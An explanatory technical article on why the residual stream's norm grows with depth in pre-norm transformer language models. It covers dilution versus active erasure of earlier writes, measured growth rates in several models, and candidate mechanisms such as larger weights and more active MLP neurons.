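# Residual stream norm growth: dilution of earlier writes as an alternative to erasing them

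## The residual stream, normalization, and two ways to lose a write

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It keeps a vector for every token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector from the one it receives and adds the two, so the result is a running total of everything the layers have produced so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because the layers exchange information only through it.

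The norm of the stream (its Euclidean length) usually grows with depth, by orders of magnitude according to *LayerRoPE* (2026). Each layer receives a copy of the stream that a normalization step has rescaled to a fixed length. As the stream grows, a vector added by an early layer therefore makes up less and less of what later layers receive, even if nothing has removed it. This is called dilution. In active erasure, a later layer removes the vector by adding its negative. Both leave late layers with little trace of the vector, but after dilution it is still in the stream.

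### The pre-norm layer

Write h for the stream at one token position. It is a list of d numbers, where d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the update for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in the following form, here with the other positions left out of the notation:

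h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

A sublayer's write is the vector it adds. Norm is the normalization step, which applies only to the sublayer's input, so h itself goes forward unscaled. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes this design, called pre-norm, as the default in most large language models.

The original transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalized the sum of each sublayer's input and output, as in h′ = Norm(h + Attention(h)). This resets the stream to a standard length after every sublayer, so the stream cannot grow with depth, but it also rescales everything that earlier layers wrote.

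Pre-norm is popular largely because it is easier to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that its gradients are well-behaved at the start of training. They could also drop the warm-up stage, a period of very small learning rates that the older design needed.

Substituting each update into the next turns the whole network into one sum. In the notation of *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), with o₀ for the token embedding (the vector that the model looks up for the input token) and oᵢ for the write of sublayer i, the stream that sublayer t reads is

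hₜ = o₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₜ₋₁

A model with L layers produces 2L writes, so GPT-3, which has 96 layers, adds 192 vectors to the embedding at every position. Each vector has a coefficient of one, so the sum weights old and new writes equally.

Although the writes are added together, their sum is not a linear function of the input. Each write oᵢ depends on the total before it through a normalization and through an attention pattern or an MLP, so deleting one write also changes later writes. Erasure requires this dependence, because a component can cancel an earlier write only if its own output depends on that write.

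### Normalization and scale

Two versions of Norm are in common use. The older is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to speed up and stabilize training. Applied to the stream, it is

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the d coordinates of h and σ their standard deviation. The vectors γ, the gain, and β, the bias, are parameters that the model learns in training, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean and kept the rescaling:

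RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h/RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

RMSNorm has no bias and takes less compute than LayerNorm, and it has replaced LayerNorm in most recent models. When the coordinates of h average to zero, both rescale h in the same way.

RMS(h) is the norm of h divided by √d, so the output of RMSNorm always has norm √d before the gain γ is applied. For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, that norm is 64. The gain stretches some coordinates and shrinks others, which puts the final output on an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. The output's length is therefore strictly fixed only before the gain. But γ is the same for every input, so the ellipsoid does not depend on the length of the incoming stream.

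It follows that the scale of the stream drops out of the read. Take any positive constant c and multiply the whole stream by it. Since RMS(ch) = c · RMS(h),

RMSNorm(ch) = γ ⊙ ch/(c · RMS(h)) = γ ⊙ h/RMS(h) = RMSNorm(h)

The same cancellation works for LayerNorm, where μ and σ are both multiplied by c. A read is the projection of the normalized stream onto a component's input weights, so if the normalized stream does not change, neither does any read. In running code the invariance is slightly inexact because implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026). With ε at one millionth and a stream whose RMS is 1, the error is about half a part in a million, and it shrinks as the stream's norm grows.

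The length of the residual stream doesn't affect what the current sublayer reads, but it does affect how much the next write can turn the stream. Suppose the stream h is doubled just before a sublayer. That sublayer reads the same normalized vector as before and produces the same write o, but the next sublayer reads 2h + o instead of h + o, and these point in different directions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that the magnitude of the stream is "close to free in the forward direction", which is right for a single read but not for the whole network.

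*SiameseNorm* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment that gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Adding an RMSNorm without learned parameters directly after the embedding of a pre-norm model raised the norm of the initial stream from about 2 to about 45, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, got worse by 0.4. The model could adapt to the longer embedding throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but the result suggests that the starting length matters.

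The normalized stream also inherits the sum from the previous section. For a component with input weights w reading through RMSNorm,

read = w · (γ ⊙ h)/RMS(h) = Σᵢ w · (γ ⊙ oᵢ)/RMS(h)

Each write contributes its own term, and all the terms have the same divisor. Elhage and colleagues handle normalization similarly, folding the gain into the neighbouring weights and treating what is left as a variable reweighting of the paths through the network. A new write that lengthens the stream raises the divisor, which shrinks the term of every old write regardless of its content. A larger gain at a later layer does not undo this, because it multiplies old and new writes alike wherever they occupy the same coordinates.

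We can express the size of an old write as its share, meaning its norm divided by the norm of the whole stream at the layer that reads it.

### Features, heads and logits

Interpretability researchers usually describe the contents of the stream in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French or the current noun being plural, that the model represents as a direction in the stream. How far the stream extends along that direction represents how strongly the property is present. A component whose input weights point along a feature's direction reads that feature.

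An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own write. Each head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over the positions in the text. Separately, two matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head carries over from the positions that receive weight. W_V projects the normalized stream at the source position down to a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and W_O maps the result back up to the d dimensions of the stream. Their product W_OV = W_O W_V, called the head's value-output matrix or OV matrix, maps any vector the head reads to the vector it writes. If a direction is an eigenvector of W_OV with a positive eigenvalue, the head copies whatever it reads along that direction. If the eigenvalue is negative, the head writes the opposite, and if it also attends mostly to its own position, it adds that opposite to the same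 stream it read from.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the unembedding also takes the normalized stream as input, the same invariance holds for it, and scaling up the whole final stream cannot make the model more confident in its prediction.

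### Clearing the stream for reuse

Information that a layer adds to the stream stays there unless another layer actively deletes it. Elhage and colleagues inferred that the stream's dimensions are a kind of memory, which should be scarce. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding MLPs have 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the following ones have 100 more. All of these neurons must communicate through the stream's d dimensions.

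The paper then reports "hints" that some components clear out old contents so that later layers can reuse the space, a role it calls memory management. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they write roughly the negative of the direction they read. Some attention heads have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrix and attend mainly to the present token, the arrangement described above. The paper describes these components as "potentially" deleting information and allows that they may do so only under certain conditions, in which case they would not be general-purpose cleaners. Neither kind of evidence shows that an actual write disappears in later layers. A neuron can have opposed input and output weights and still fire too rarely, or too weakly, to clear anything.

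*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) gives the idea a testable definition and finds heads that satisfy it in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. Erasure happens in three steps: a component adds its output to the stream, later components read and use that output, and then an erasing component reads it and writes a negative version. The erasure is active because the erasing component responds to the earlier write. A later write that happened to point the opposite way would also shorten the stream along that direction, but it would occur whether or not the earlier write was there.

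### A worked example

A two-dimensional example can show both ways of losing a write. Suppose an early layer writes v = (3, 0) and everything else in the stream adds up to (0, 4). The stream is then (3, 4), with norm 5. For simplicity, suppose also that normalization rescales the stream to length 1 and that the gain is 1 everywhere. The normalized stream is (0.6, 0.8), so a component with input weights (1, 0), which point along v, reads 0.6.

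Under active erasure, a later component reads v and writes (−3, 0). The stream becomes (0, 4), and the component with weights (1, 0) reads zero. Under dilution, a later layer makes a larger write at right angles to v, say (0, 12), and the stream becomes (3, 16). No component has subtracted the 3, but the norm has risen to about 16.3, so the read drops to 0.18.

The table adds the projection ratio, (h · v)/‖v‖², which Janiak and colleagues use to measure how much of a write remains in the stream. It equals 1 when the write is fully present and 0 when it is gone.

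| | Stream | Norm | Normalized stream | Projection ratio on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1 |
| After active erasure | (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| After dilution | (3, 16) | 16.3 | (0.18, 0.98) | 1 |

The two outcomes are nearly the same for the next layer, since (0, 1) and (0.18, 0.98) point in almost the same direction, and a still larger second write would bring them closer. In the unnormalized stream they are easy to distinguish, because erasure shortened the stream and reduced the projection ratio to 0, while dilution more than tripled the stream's length and left the ratio at 1. The share of v measures only dilution. It falls from 3/5 to 3/16.3 under dilution but rises to 3/4 under erasure, because it is calculated from the length of v and doesn't account for the write that cancelled v.

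Unlike dilution, erasure is also selective. Subtracting v left the stream's other contents in place, and they are now all that remains. Writing (0, 12) reduced the shares of both v and those contents. The share of the original (0, 4) fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

Some authors use the word dilution with a different emphasis. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the team behind the Kimi language models applies it to the shrinking share of any one layer in the sum. Li and colleagues apply it to the deep layers, whose new writes have less and less effect on a stream whose norm is already large. In this example, dilution refers to the old write v and to what a later component can still read of it.

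That component can still read all of the diluted write. With input weights of (3.3, 0) instead of (1, 0), it would get 0.6 from the diluted stream, as it did at the start, though it would amplify anything else along that direction by the same factor. It would get zero from the erased stream at any weight.

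## How the norm grows from layer to layer in measured models

Researchers measure residual stream growth by running prompts through a model and recording the stream's norm at every token position after each layer. A layer's growth factor is the norm after the layer divided by the norm before it. A factor of 1.05 means the norm grew by 5%, and a factor below 1 means it shrank.

Some papers plot the standard deviation or variance of the stream's coordinates instead of the norm. When the coordinates average to zero, the standard deviation is the norm divided by √d, so it has the same growth factor. The variance grows with the square of the norm, so its curve is steeper. If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, the variance grows by 9.2%, and a hundredfold rise in variance corresponds to a tenfold rise in norm.

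### GPT-2 and other models of its generation

Measurements from 2023 cover GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and several other open models of the period. The prompts were dozens of texts that GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training data, and a few handwritten ones. The averages exclude position 0, which holds a special marker instead of ordinary text and behaves differently.

In GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the residual stream norm grows by a factor that stays close to 1.045 per layer from layer 5 to layer 41 of 48. This exponential growth makes the norm about 4.9 times as large over those 36 layers, doubling it roughly every 16 layers. The norms of the attention and MLP writes grow at about the same rate, although the attention writes begin to lag at around layer 30.

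Most of the other models also have long stretches of exponential growth. But in the two smallest models, GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, the norm grows faster than exponentially, so the growth factor rises with depth. In some of EleutherAI's open models, the norm falls over part of the network.

A falling norm tells us something about the writes. If a layer adds the write o to the stream h, then

‖h + o‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·o + ‖o‖²

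A write o at right angles to the stream h has h·o = 0 and always increases the stream's norm. The norm can fall only if h·o is less than −‖o‖²/2, so the write has to point partly against what the stream already contains. The falling curves therefore show that some layers in these models cancel part of the existing sum. They don't show which earlier write is shrinking, or whether the layer responsible reads that write.

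At position 0 and at padding positions (filler tokens that bring prompts to a common length), the norm follows a U-shaped curve instead of rising steadily as it does at other positions. In GPT2-XL, the growth factor at position 0 is also very large in the first layers.

One conjecture is that norms fall at these positions because the positions are predictable, which makes earlier writes easier to cancel. Attention in these models only uses the current and earlier positions, so position 0 receives no information from the rest of the text. If every prompt starts with the same marker, the stream at that position takes the same values every time. The model could learn those values in training, including the number by which normalization divides, and could then write vectors of the right length to cancel earlier ones. Padding positions are similarly repetitive.

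### Exponential growth and power laws

Exponential growth has the form ‖hₗ‖ = C · gˡ, where l is the layer number and g the growth factor. Taking logarithms gives

log ‖hₗ‖ = log C + l · log g

On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary horizontal axis, this is a straight line with slope log g. The main alternative is a power law, ‖hₗ‖ = C · lᵖ, for which

log ‖hₗ‖ = log C + p · log l

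On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, a power law l^p, where l is the layer number, rises quickly at first and then flattens. It becomes a straight line only if the horizontal axis is logarithmic too. Its growth factor from layer l to the next is approximately 1 + p/l, which gets closer to 1 with every layer.

We would expect a power law if the writes stayed the same size. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the case of L independent random vectors, each of length 1. The expected squared norm of their sum is L, so the norm is about √L and p is 1/2. If the vectors all pointed the same way, the norm would be L and p would be 1. According to *LayerRoPE*, the Kimi team's analysis also gives growth in proportion to L for streams that add every write with equal weight.

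The norm grows exponentially only if the writes grow along with the stream. Suppose that every layer's write is at right angles to the stream and has a norm equal to a fixed fraction r of the stream's norm. Each layer then multiplies the norm by the same factor, √(1 + r²). GPT2-XL's factor of 1.045 would need an r of about 0.30, or only 0.045 if the writes pointed along the stream instead. One reason for the writes to grow, which *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* points out, is that a layer can overwrite a sum of L unit vectors only if its own output has a norm of about √L.

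Exponential and power-law growth are easy to distinguish over a long stretch of layers. In GPT2-XL, the norm grows 4.9-fold between layers 5 and 41. By layer 23, halfway through, an exponential curve with these endpoints would have grown by a factor of 2.2, and a power law by a factor of about 3.2. The power law's growth factor per layer would also fall from 1.15 at the start to 1.02 at the end, instead of staying constant.

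Exponential and power-law growth are nearly the same over a short stretch of layers. Between layers 20 and 28, exponential growth of 4.5% per layer multiplies the norm by 1.42. A power law with p just above 1 matches it at both endpoints and differs by only 1.5% at layer 24. Variation between tokens and prompts could easily hide a gap of that size. A model with 12 or 16 layers has a usable stretch little longer than this once we exclude the first and last few layers, where growth is often irregular. Plotting the growth factor per layer helps somewhat, because it should be flat for an exponential and fall for a power law, but here it would only fall from about 1.052 to 1.039.

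The total growth between two layers can't separate the two forms at all, since we can draw either curve through any two points.

### Write and stream norms in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues compared the norms of writes with the norm of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, using 10 random grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They divided the norm of each attention write by the norm of the stream entering the layer, and the norm of each MLP write by the norm of the stream after the attention write had joined it. They also computed the ratio for the whole layer. Unlike the share defined earlier, which describes an old write when a later layer reads it, these ratios describe a new write as it joins the stream.

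The stream grows rapidly with depth, and the writes grow more slowly. The ratio of write to stream is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and recovers in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B show the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on model size.

The ratio limits how fast the stream can grow. If a layer's write has r times the norm of the stream, the stream's norm can grow by a factor of at most 1 + r, which happens when the write points in the same direction as the stream. A steady ratio in the first half is therefore compatible with exponential growth there. After the middle, the ratio drops and so does the limit. The actual growth factor may not drop, because the angle between write and stream also changes at about this depth, so that writes reinforce the stream more. But a single exponential across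 all 80 layers would require the change in angle to offset the drop in ratio almost exactly. Csordás and colleagues call the growth rapid and do not fit a curve to it.

The drop near the middle of the three Llama models does not fully generalize to Qwen 3, a family of models from Alibaba. The later layers of Qwen 3 models keep a more stable ratio, especially in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B reverses the pattern, with early layers contributing less than late ones. All of these measurements use mathematics problems, so the exact position of the drop may differ for other kinds of text.

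### Norm curves from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model on 100 billion tokens and reported that its residual stream norm grew nearly exponentially with depth.

A high growth factor in the first few layers may mostly reflect a short embedding. In the variant with a rescaled embedding, the early part of the curve is flatter. Adding a write of norm 2 at right angles to the ordinary embedding, which also has norm 2, gives a growth factor of 1.41. Adding the same write to the rescaled embedding, which has norm 45, gives 1.001.

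Two other training studies find that the norm grows with depth but don't establish the shape of the growth curve. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* trained a Llama-style model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and found that both the magnitude and the variance of the residual stream clearly increase with depth. *LayerRoPE* plots the variance after every layer of two pre-norm models, with 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the variance rises in both. It also surveys 16 released models, but it reports their normalization weights rather than their norm curves.

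*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives growth factors for three released models, one old and two newer. It fits a linear model to the stream's changes from layer to layer, breaking them down into modes that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor per layer. When the quantities tracked by the linear model also included the logarithm of the norm, its fastest-growing mode had a factor close to the measured growth of the norm.

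| Model | Measured growth factor per layer | Factor of the fastest-growing mode | Total growth over the analysed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.111 | 1.137 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.077 | 1.107 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.326 | 1.291 | 4.4 |

*Intrinsic Structure* describes the fitted and measured growth factors per layer as agreeing within a few percent. They do, but this comparison understates the difference in growth because most of each factor is the 1 that represents no change. For Gemma-2-2B, the fitted growth is 10.7% per layer and the measured growth is 7.7%, a difference that would compound to a factor of about 2.3 over 30 layers. The fit also can't be used to test whether the growth is exponential, because a mode with a fixed factor per layer is exponential by construction.

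The table also shows that a growth factor is hard to interpret without the range of layers it applies to. At 1.326 per layer, the norm reaches 4.4 times its starting value in just over five layers. Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers, and the same rate over all of them would multiply the norm by more than 25,000. In GPT-2 small, 1.111 per layer compounds to only about 3.5 over 12 layers, which is less than the total of 4.3. A constant rate cannot produce both figures, and the 2023 curves for this model already showed that the growth factor changes with depth.

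### Position 0 and massive activations

A small number of extreme values can make an average norm misleading. In many language models, a few coordinates of the stream become far larger than the rest at certain positions, most often the first. Researchers call these massive activations, and *LayerRoPE* cites work that found some that were more than 3,000 times the mean.

The norm is computed from squared coordinates, so a single massive activation can dominate it. If a 4,096-dimensional stream has one coordinate of size 3,000 and the rest of size 1, its norm is about 3,001. Without the large coordinate, it would be 64. If all the other coordinates then grow tenfold over the following layers while the large one stays the same, the norm rises only to about 3,067, or by 2%. The curve looks flat even though almost every coordinate has grown. Conversely, when a massive activation first appears,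 the curve jumps even though nearly all the coordinates are unchanged.

A position with an extreme norm has a similar effect on an average over positions. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the norm at position 0 peaks at 310× in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and at 11× in layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B. If 99 positions of a 100-token prompt have a norm of 1 and position 0 has a norm of 310, the mean is 4.1 and the median is 1.

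Gahtan and colleagues studied how similar the stream is at different layers, rather than its norm, but their results show how much these extremes can matter. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each of 16 models and averaged the stream over positions. They then compared the similarity between layers with the value expected if all writes were at right angles to one another. By default, Gemma 3 12B was the only model whose layers were less similar than this reference, by about 18%. They repeated the analysis on six of the models with three kinds of control:

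- using position 1 only, which leaves out the beginning-of-text marker
- rescaling the stream at every token to length 1 before averaging
- removing the one or three directions along which the stream varies most between passages.

With each of these controls, the layers of Gemma 3 12B went from less similar than expected to 27% to 42% more similar than expected. For Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the marker raised the figure from 24% to 41%. The first control relies on a single position, which can be unrepresentative, and it changed the results for Qwen 3.5 substantially. Gahtan and colleagues therefore treat the controls as sensitivity checks and keep the default measurement.

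A study of norm growth can use two of these controls, but not the second, which would set every norm to 1. The 2023 measurements dropped position 0, which is simple but misses massive activations at later positions. A careful study would therefore also report the median over positions and recompute the norm without the largest coordinates or directions. If the norm still grows at the same rate without them, the growth is spread across the stream.

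The norm without massive activations is better for finding out whether the stream as a whole is growing. The full norm is better for measuring dilution, because normalization divides by it, and a massive activation at some position therefore shrinks everything else that a later layer reads there.

### How far "exponential" generalizes

The evidence for exponential growth is strongest for the middle layers of GPT2-XL at ordinary token positions, where the norm grows by nearly the same factor at each of 36 layers. Li and colleagues' model, a recent pre-norm design, shows near-exponential growth. Neither result covers position 0 or the first few layers, where the norm can grow rapidly if the embedding has a small norm.

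For larger current models, the evidence supports rapid growth but not one constant rate. The drop in the write-to-stream ratio makes a single exponential unlikely across the full depth of the Llama 3.1 models, though this may not hold for Qwen 3. Growth rates vary too much between models to use one model's rate for another. The norm grows by 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL and by more per layer in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, even though their total growth over the analysed layers is smaller. The norm falls in some EleutherAI models, so growth at every layer is not a general law.

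If a write stays in place, its total dilution depends on how much the stream's norm grows afterward, not on whether that growth is exponential. When the norm grows by a factor of 4.9, the write's share falls to about a fifth. The shape of the growth curve determines at which layers the loss happens. Under exponential growth, a write loses the same fraction of its remaining share at every layer. Under a power law, most of the loss comes early, and writes from the middle of the network keep much of their share to the end.

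## What makes the norm grow

How much a write lengthens the residual stream depends on the write's own length and on its angle to the stream. Both enter through the identity from the previous section:

‖h + o‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·o + ‖o‖²

If we make an assumption about the writes, we can apply the identity at each layer to find how the norm grows through the network.

### Three growth regimes

Writes of constant length give the two power laws described earlier. If the embedding has norm e and every layer's write has norm a, writes at right angles to the stream give

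‖hₗ‖ = √(e² + l·a²)

which approaches growth in proportion to √l. The design in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies on this rule: it divides the stream by the square root of the number of sublayers so far, which keeps the scale steady only if the writes are independent.

Writes that point exactly along the stream give linear growth:

‖hₗ‖ = e + l·a

If writes are only partly aligned with the stream, its norm still grows linearly in the long run, but with a smaller slope. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the write and the stream, and suppose c stays constant and positive. Once the stream is much longer than the write, adding a write of length a lengthens the stream by about a·c.

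Writes of equal length can't produce anything faster, since the sum of several vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. The earlier formula for exponential growth, in which every write has r times the norm of the stream, extends from right angles to any constant cosine c:

‖hₗ₊₁‖ = ‖hₗ‖ · √(1 + 2rc + r²)

If the residual stream starts with a norm of 1 and each layer adds a write of length 1 at right angles to it, the norm reaches 7 after 48 layers and 9.8 after 96. Exponential growth of 4.5% per layer from the same start brings it to 8.3 after 48 layers and 68 after 96. Writes of length 1 in the same direction as the stream would bring it to 49 and 97.

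*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) uses the last formula, with c = 0, to explain exponential growth in several models. This version of the formula is correct for writes at right angles to the stream, but the paper describes the writes as approximately aligned with it. The explanation also depends on a constant r, which is equivalent to exponential growth, so it leaves open why r should stay constant while the stream gets many times longer.

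### The writes behind a growth factor of 1.045

We can turn the formula around to find how long the writes must be for a given growth factor g:

r = −c + √(c² + g² − 1)

GPT2-XL's growth factor g is 1.045, so g² − 1 is about 0.092. The 4.5% and 30% given earlier are for writes along the stream and at right angles to it, and the table adds other angles.

| Cosine between write and stream | Required write norm, as a percentage of the stream's norm |
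|---|---|
| −0.2 | 56% |
| −0.1 | 42% |
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 4.5% |

When the cosine between a write and the stream is near zero, a small change in the angle greatly affects how large the write must be to produce a given norm growth. A cosine of 0.1 is still close to a right angle, but it lowers the required write by more than a quarter. It is also well above chance in GPT2-XL's 1,600-dimensional stream, where the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 0.025 in magnitude.

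These percentages are for a whole layer, which writes to the stream twice. If the attention and MLP writes have equal norms and are at right angles to the stream and to each other, each must have a norm of about 21% of the stream's. Whatever the angles, the two norms must add up to at least 4.5% of the stream's norm.

The researchers who made the 2023 measurements expected the writes to be roughly uncorrelated with the stream. Under that assumption, the measured norms predicted far less growth than was observed, while full alignment would have produced far too much. The writes in GPT2-XL must therefore be partly aligned with the stream and shorter than 30% of its norm, though the researchers did not measure the cosine between the two.

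Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's write and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. It is close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and then mostly negative until about the middle of the network, where it turns positive. The stream still grows rapidly through the first half. By the law of cosines, a layer with a negative cosine c lengthens the stream only if its write is longer than 2|c| times the stream's norm, so the layers before the middle need comparatively long writes. After the middle, shorter writes are enough for the same growth, and the measured writes are shorter relative to the stream.

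### Growth before and during training

At initialization, when the weights are still random, the norm grows as √l. Xiong and colleagues proved this for a simplified pre-norm transformer with one attention head, square weight matrices and random Gaussian inputs. They also set the weights that determine the attention pattern to zero, so each position attends equally to all positions.

The result follows from the size of each write. A normalized vector has squared norm d, and random weight matrices of the standard scale preserve this on average. The MLP's activation function, a ReLU, sets negative values to zero, which halves the expected squared norm, so the MLP write has an expected squared norm of d/2. Attention averages the normalized vectors of all positions, so its write has an expected squared norm of at most d, and close to zero if those vectors are unrelated. Because the weights are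 random, the writes are uncorrelated with the stream and the middle term of the identity averages out. Each layer therefore adds between d/2 and 3d/2:

(1 + l/2)·d ≤ E‖hₗ‖² ≤ (1 + 3l/2)·d

Here E is the average over random weights and inputs. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) separately derives the same linear growth of the variance.

If every layer adds the same amount within these limits, the norm grows by a factor of 2.5 to 2.7 between layers 5 and 41. In the trained GPT2-XL it grows by a factor of 4.9 over those layers, so random initialization explains only part of the growth.

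Training changes both the amount and the shape of the growth. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) tracked the variance of the stream in a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters from initialization through the first 6.3 billion tokens of training. At initialization, the variance grew roughly linearly with depth, as the theory predicts, but during training the growth became what the paper describes as exponential. Models with 400 million and 3.2 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The pre-norm design therefore permits exponential growth, but the model learns it during training.

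*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) argues that a layer needs a longer write to overwrite a longer stream, which is one possible reason the norm grows. To overwrite everything before it, a layer would need a write as long as the stream so far. If every layer made such a write at right angles to the stream, the norm would grow by a factor of √2 per layer and double every two layers. GPT2-XL's layers write far less than that, but their writes would still have to grow in proportion to the stream for each layer to turn it by the same angle. Another proposal is that the growth serves to remove old information.

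Either reason would explain why training might favour exponential growth, but not how a layer produces a longer write when it can't detect how long the stream is.

### Why normalization makes exponential growth puzzling

Without normalization, exponential growth would be easy to explain. For a fixed attention pattern, an attention head is a linear function of the stream, so doubling the stream would double the head's write. The write would automatically stay a fixed fraction of the stream, and the growth would compound.

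In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested a design that normalizes each sublayer's input as usual but multiplies its output by the current scale of the stream. Early in training, the outputs were strongly correlated with the inputs, so each layer usually scaled up the stream. These increases compounded into exponential growth in the norm, and training became highly unstable.

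An ordinary pre-norm transformer contains no such multiplication. Each sublayer normalizes its input, so increasing the stream's norm alone does not change what the sublayer writes. Yet the attention and MLP writes in GPT2-XL grow at roughly the same rate as the stream. The 2023 researchers considered two explanations for this.

The simpler explanation for the norm's growth is that later layers have larger weights. Training sets these weights so that each layer produces writes of a suitable length without any information about the stream's norm.

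The alternative is that some property of the stream other than its norm passes through normalization and lengthens the writes. The researchers suggested that this property is the number of features in the stream. Suppose two streams are both normalized to length 2. One contains a single feature, and the other contains two equally strong features at right angles, each with a component of √2. If a layer has a neuron for each feature and both neurons write in the same direction, the write has length 2 for the first stream and 2√2, about 2.8, for the second. If later streams contain more features, the same weights could produce longer writes in later layers. In this example the write grows with the square root of the number of features, so a 4.9-fold increase in write length would require about 24 times as many features.

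The two explanations differ in what they imply for individual tokens. If the weights fix the length of a write, a token with an unusually short stream gets a write about as long as any other token's. Figliolia and Millidge point out that the layer can then match the stream's norm only on average, so its writes are too long for some tokens and too short for others. Suppose the average stream has norm 1 and a layer writes vectors of norm 0.3 at right angles to the stream. A stream of norm 0.5 then grows by 17%, while one of norm 2 grows by 1%. The relative differences between tokens' norms would shrink from layer to layer, unless differences in the angles or write lengths offset this.

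### Tests on GPT2-XL's weights

One experiment tested whether the growth is built into the weights by giving the layers inputs that did not depend on depth. If the outputs still grew from layer to layer, the cause had to be in the layers themselves.

For attention, the evidence comes from the Frobenius norms of the heads' OV matrices. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It measures how much the matrix lengthens a typical random input: if the input's coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared length of the output is the square of the Frobenius norm. In GPT2-XL, which has 25 heads per layer, these norms grow approximately exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the actual attention writes. The attention bias, a vector that the sublayer adds regardless of input, is negligible except in the final layers.

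The absolute size did not match, however. When the researchers passed a random vector through all 25 OV matrices in a layer and added the results, the sum was about five times as long as the real attention write. They suggested that heads may put much of their attention on position 0, where the OV matrices may produce smaller outputs, or that random vectors may be a poor model of the residual stream. A discrepancy that is the same at every layer does not affect the growth rate, so the result still supports larger weights as an explanation, but it also shows that something besides the size of the OV matrices affects the length of the writes.

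For the MLPs, the researchers fed in random Gaussian vectors with mean 0 and variance 1. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew exponentially at the same rate as the real MLP writes. Random vectors contain no information about which layer they are in, so this growth must come from the MLPs' parameters. If the outputs had not grown, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the random vectors might have been too unlike real streams.

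A search for the parameters responsible found no individual MLP weight component whose norm increased at the expected rate. However, the fraction of active neurons, meaning those with a positive input to their activation function, rose exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, both in real runs and with random inputs.

Parameters can activate more neurons without getting larger, because a neuron with a negative bias is active more often when that bias is closer to zero. A neuron with input weights w and bias b receives w·x + b. If x is a standard Gaussian vector, this sum is positive with probability Φ(b/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bias of −2‖w‖ makes the neuron active for 2.3% of inputs, and a bias of −‖w‖ makes it active for 16%.

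Longer writes need substantially more active neurons. If the neurons' contributions are equally strong and orthogonal, the length of the write grows with the square root of the number of active neurons. Growth of 4.5% per layer then requires 9.2% more active neurons per layer, or 3.7 times as many after 15 layers. This can't continue indefinitely, because the fraction of neurons that are active can't exceed 1.

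Random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real streams did and produced much longer MLP outputs. The researchers could not say which property of the real streams explains the difference. Random vectors may effectively contain more features, in which case the number of features would affect the length of the write after all.

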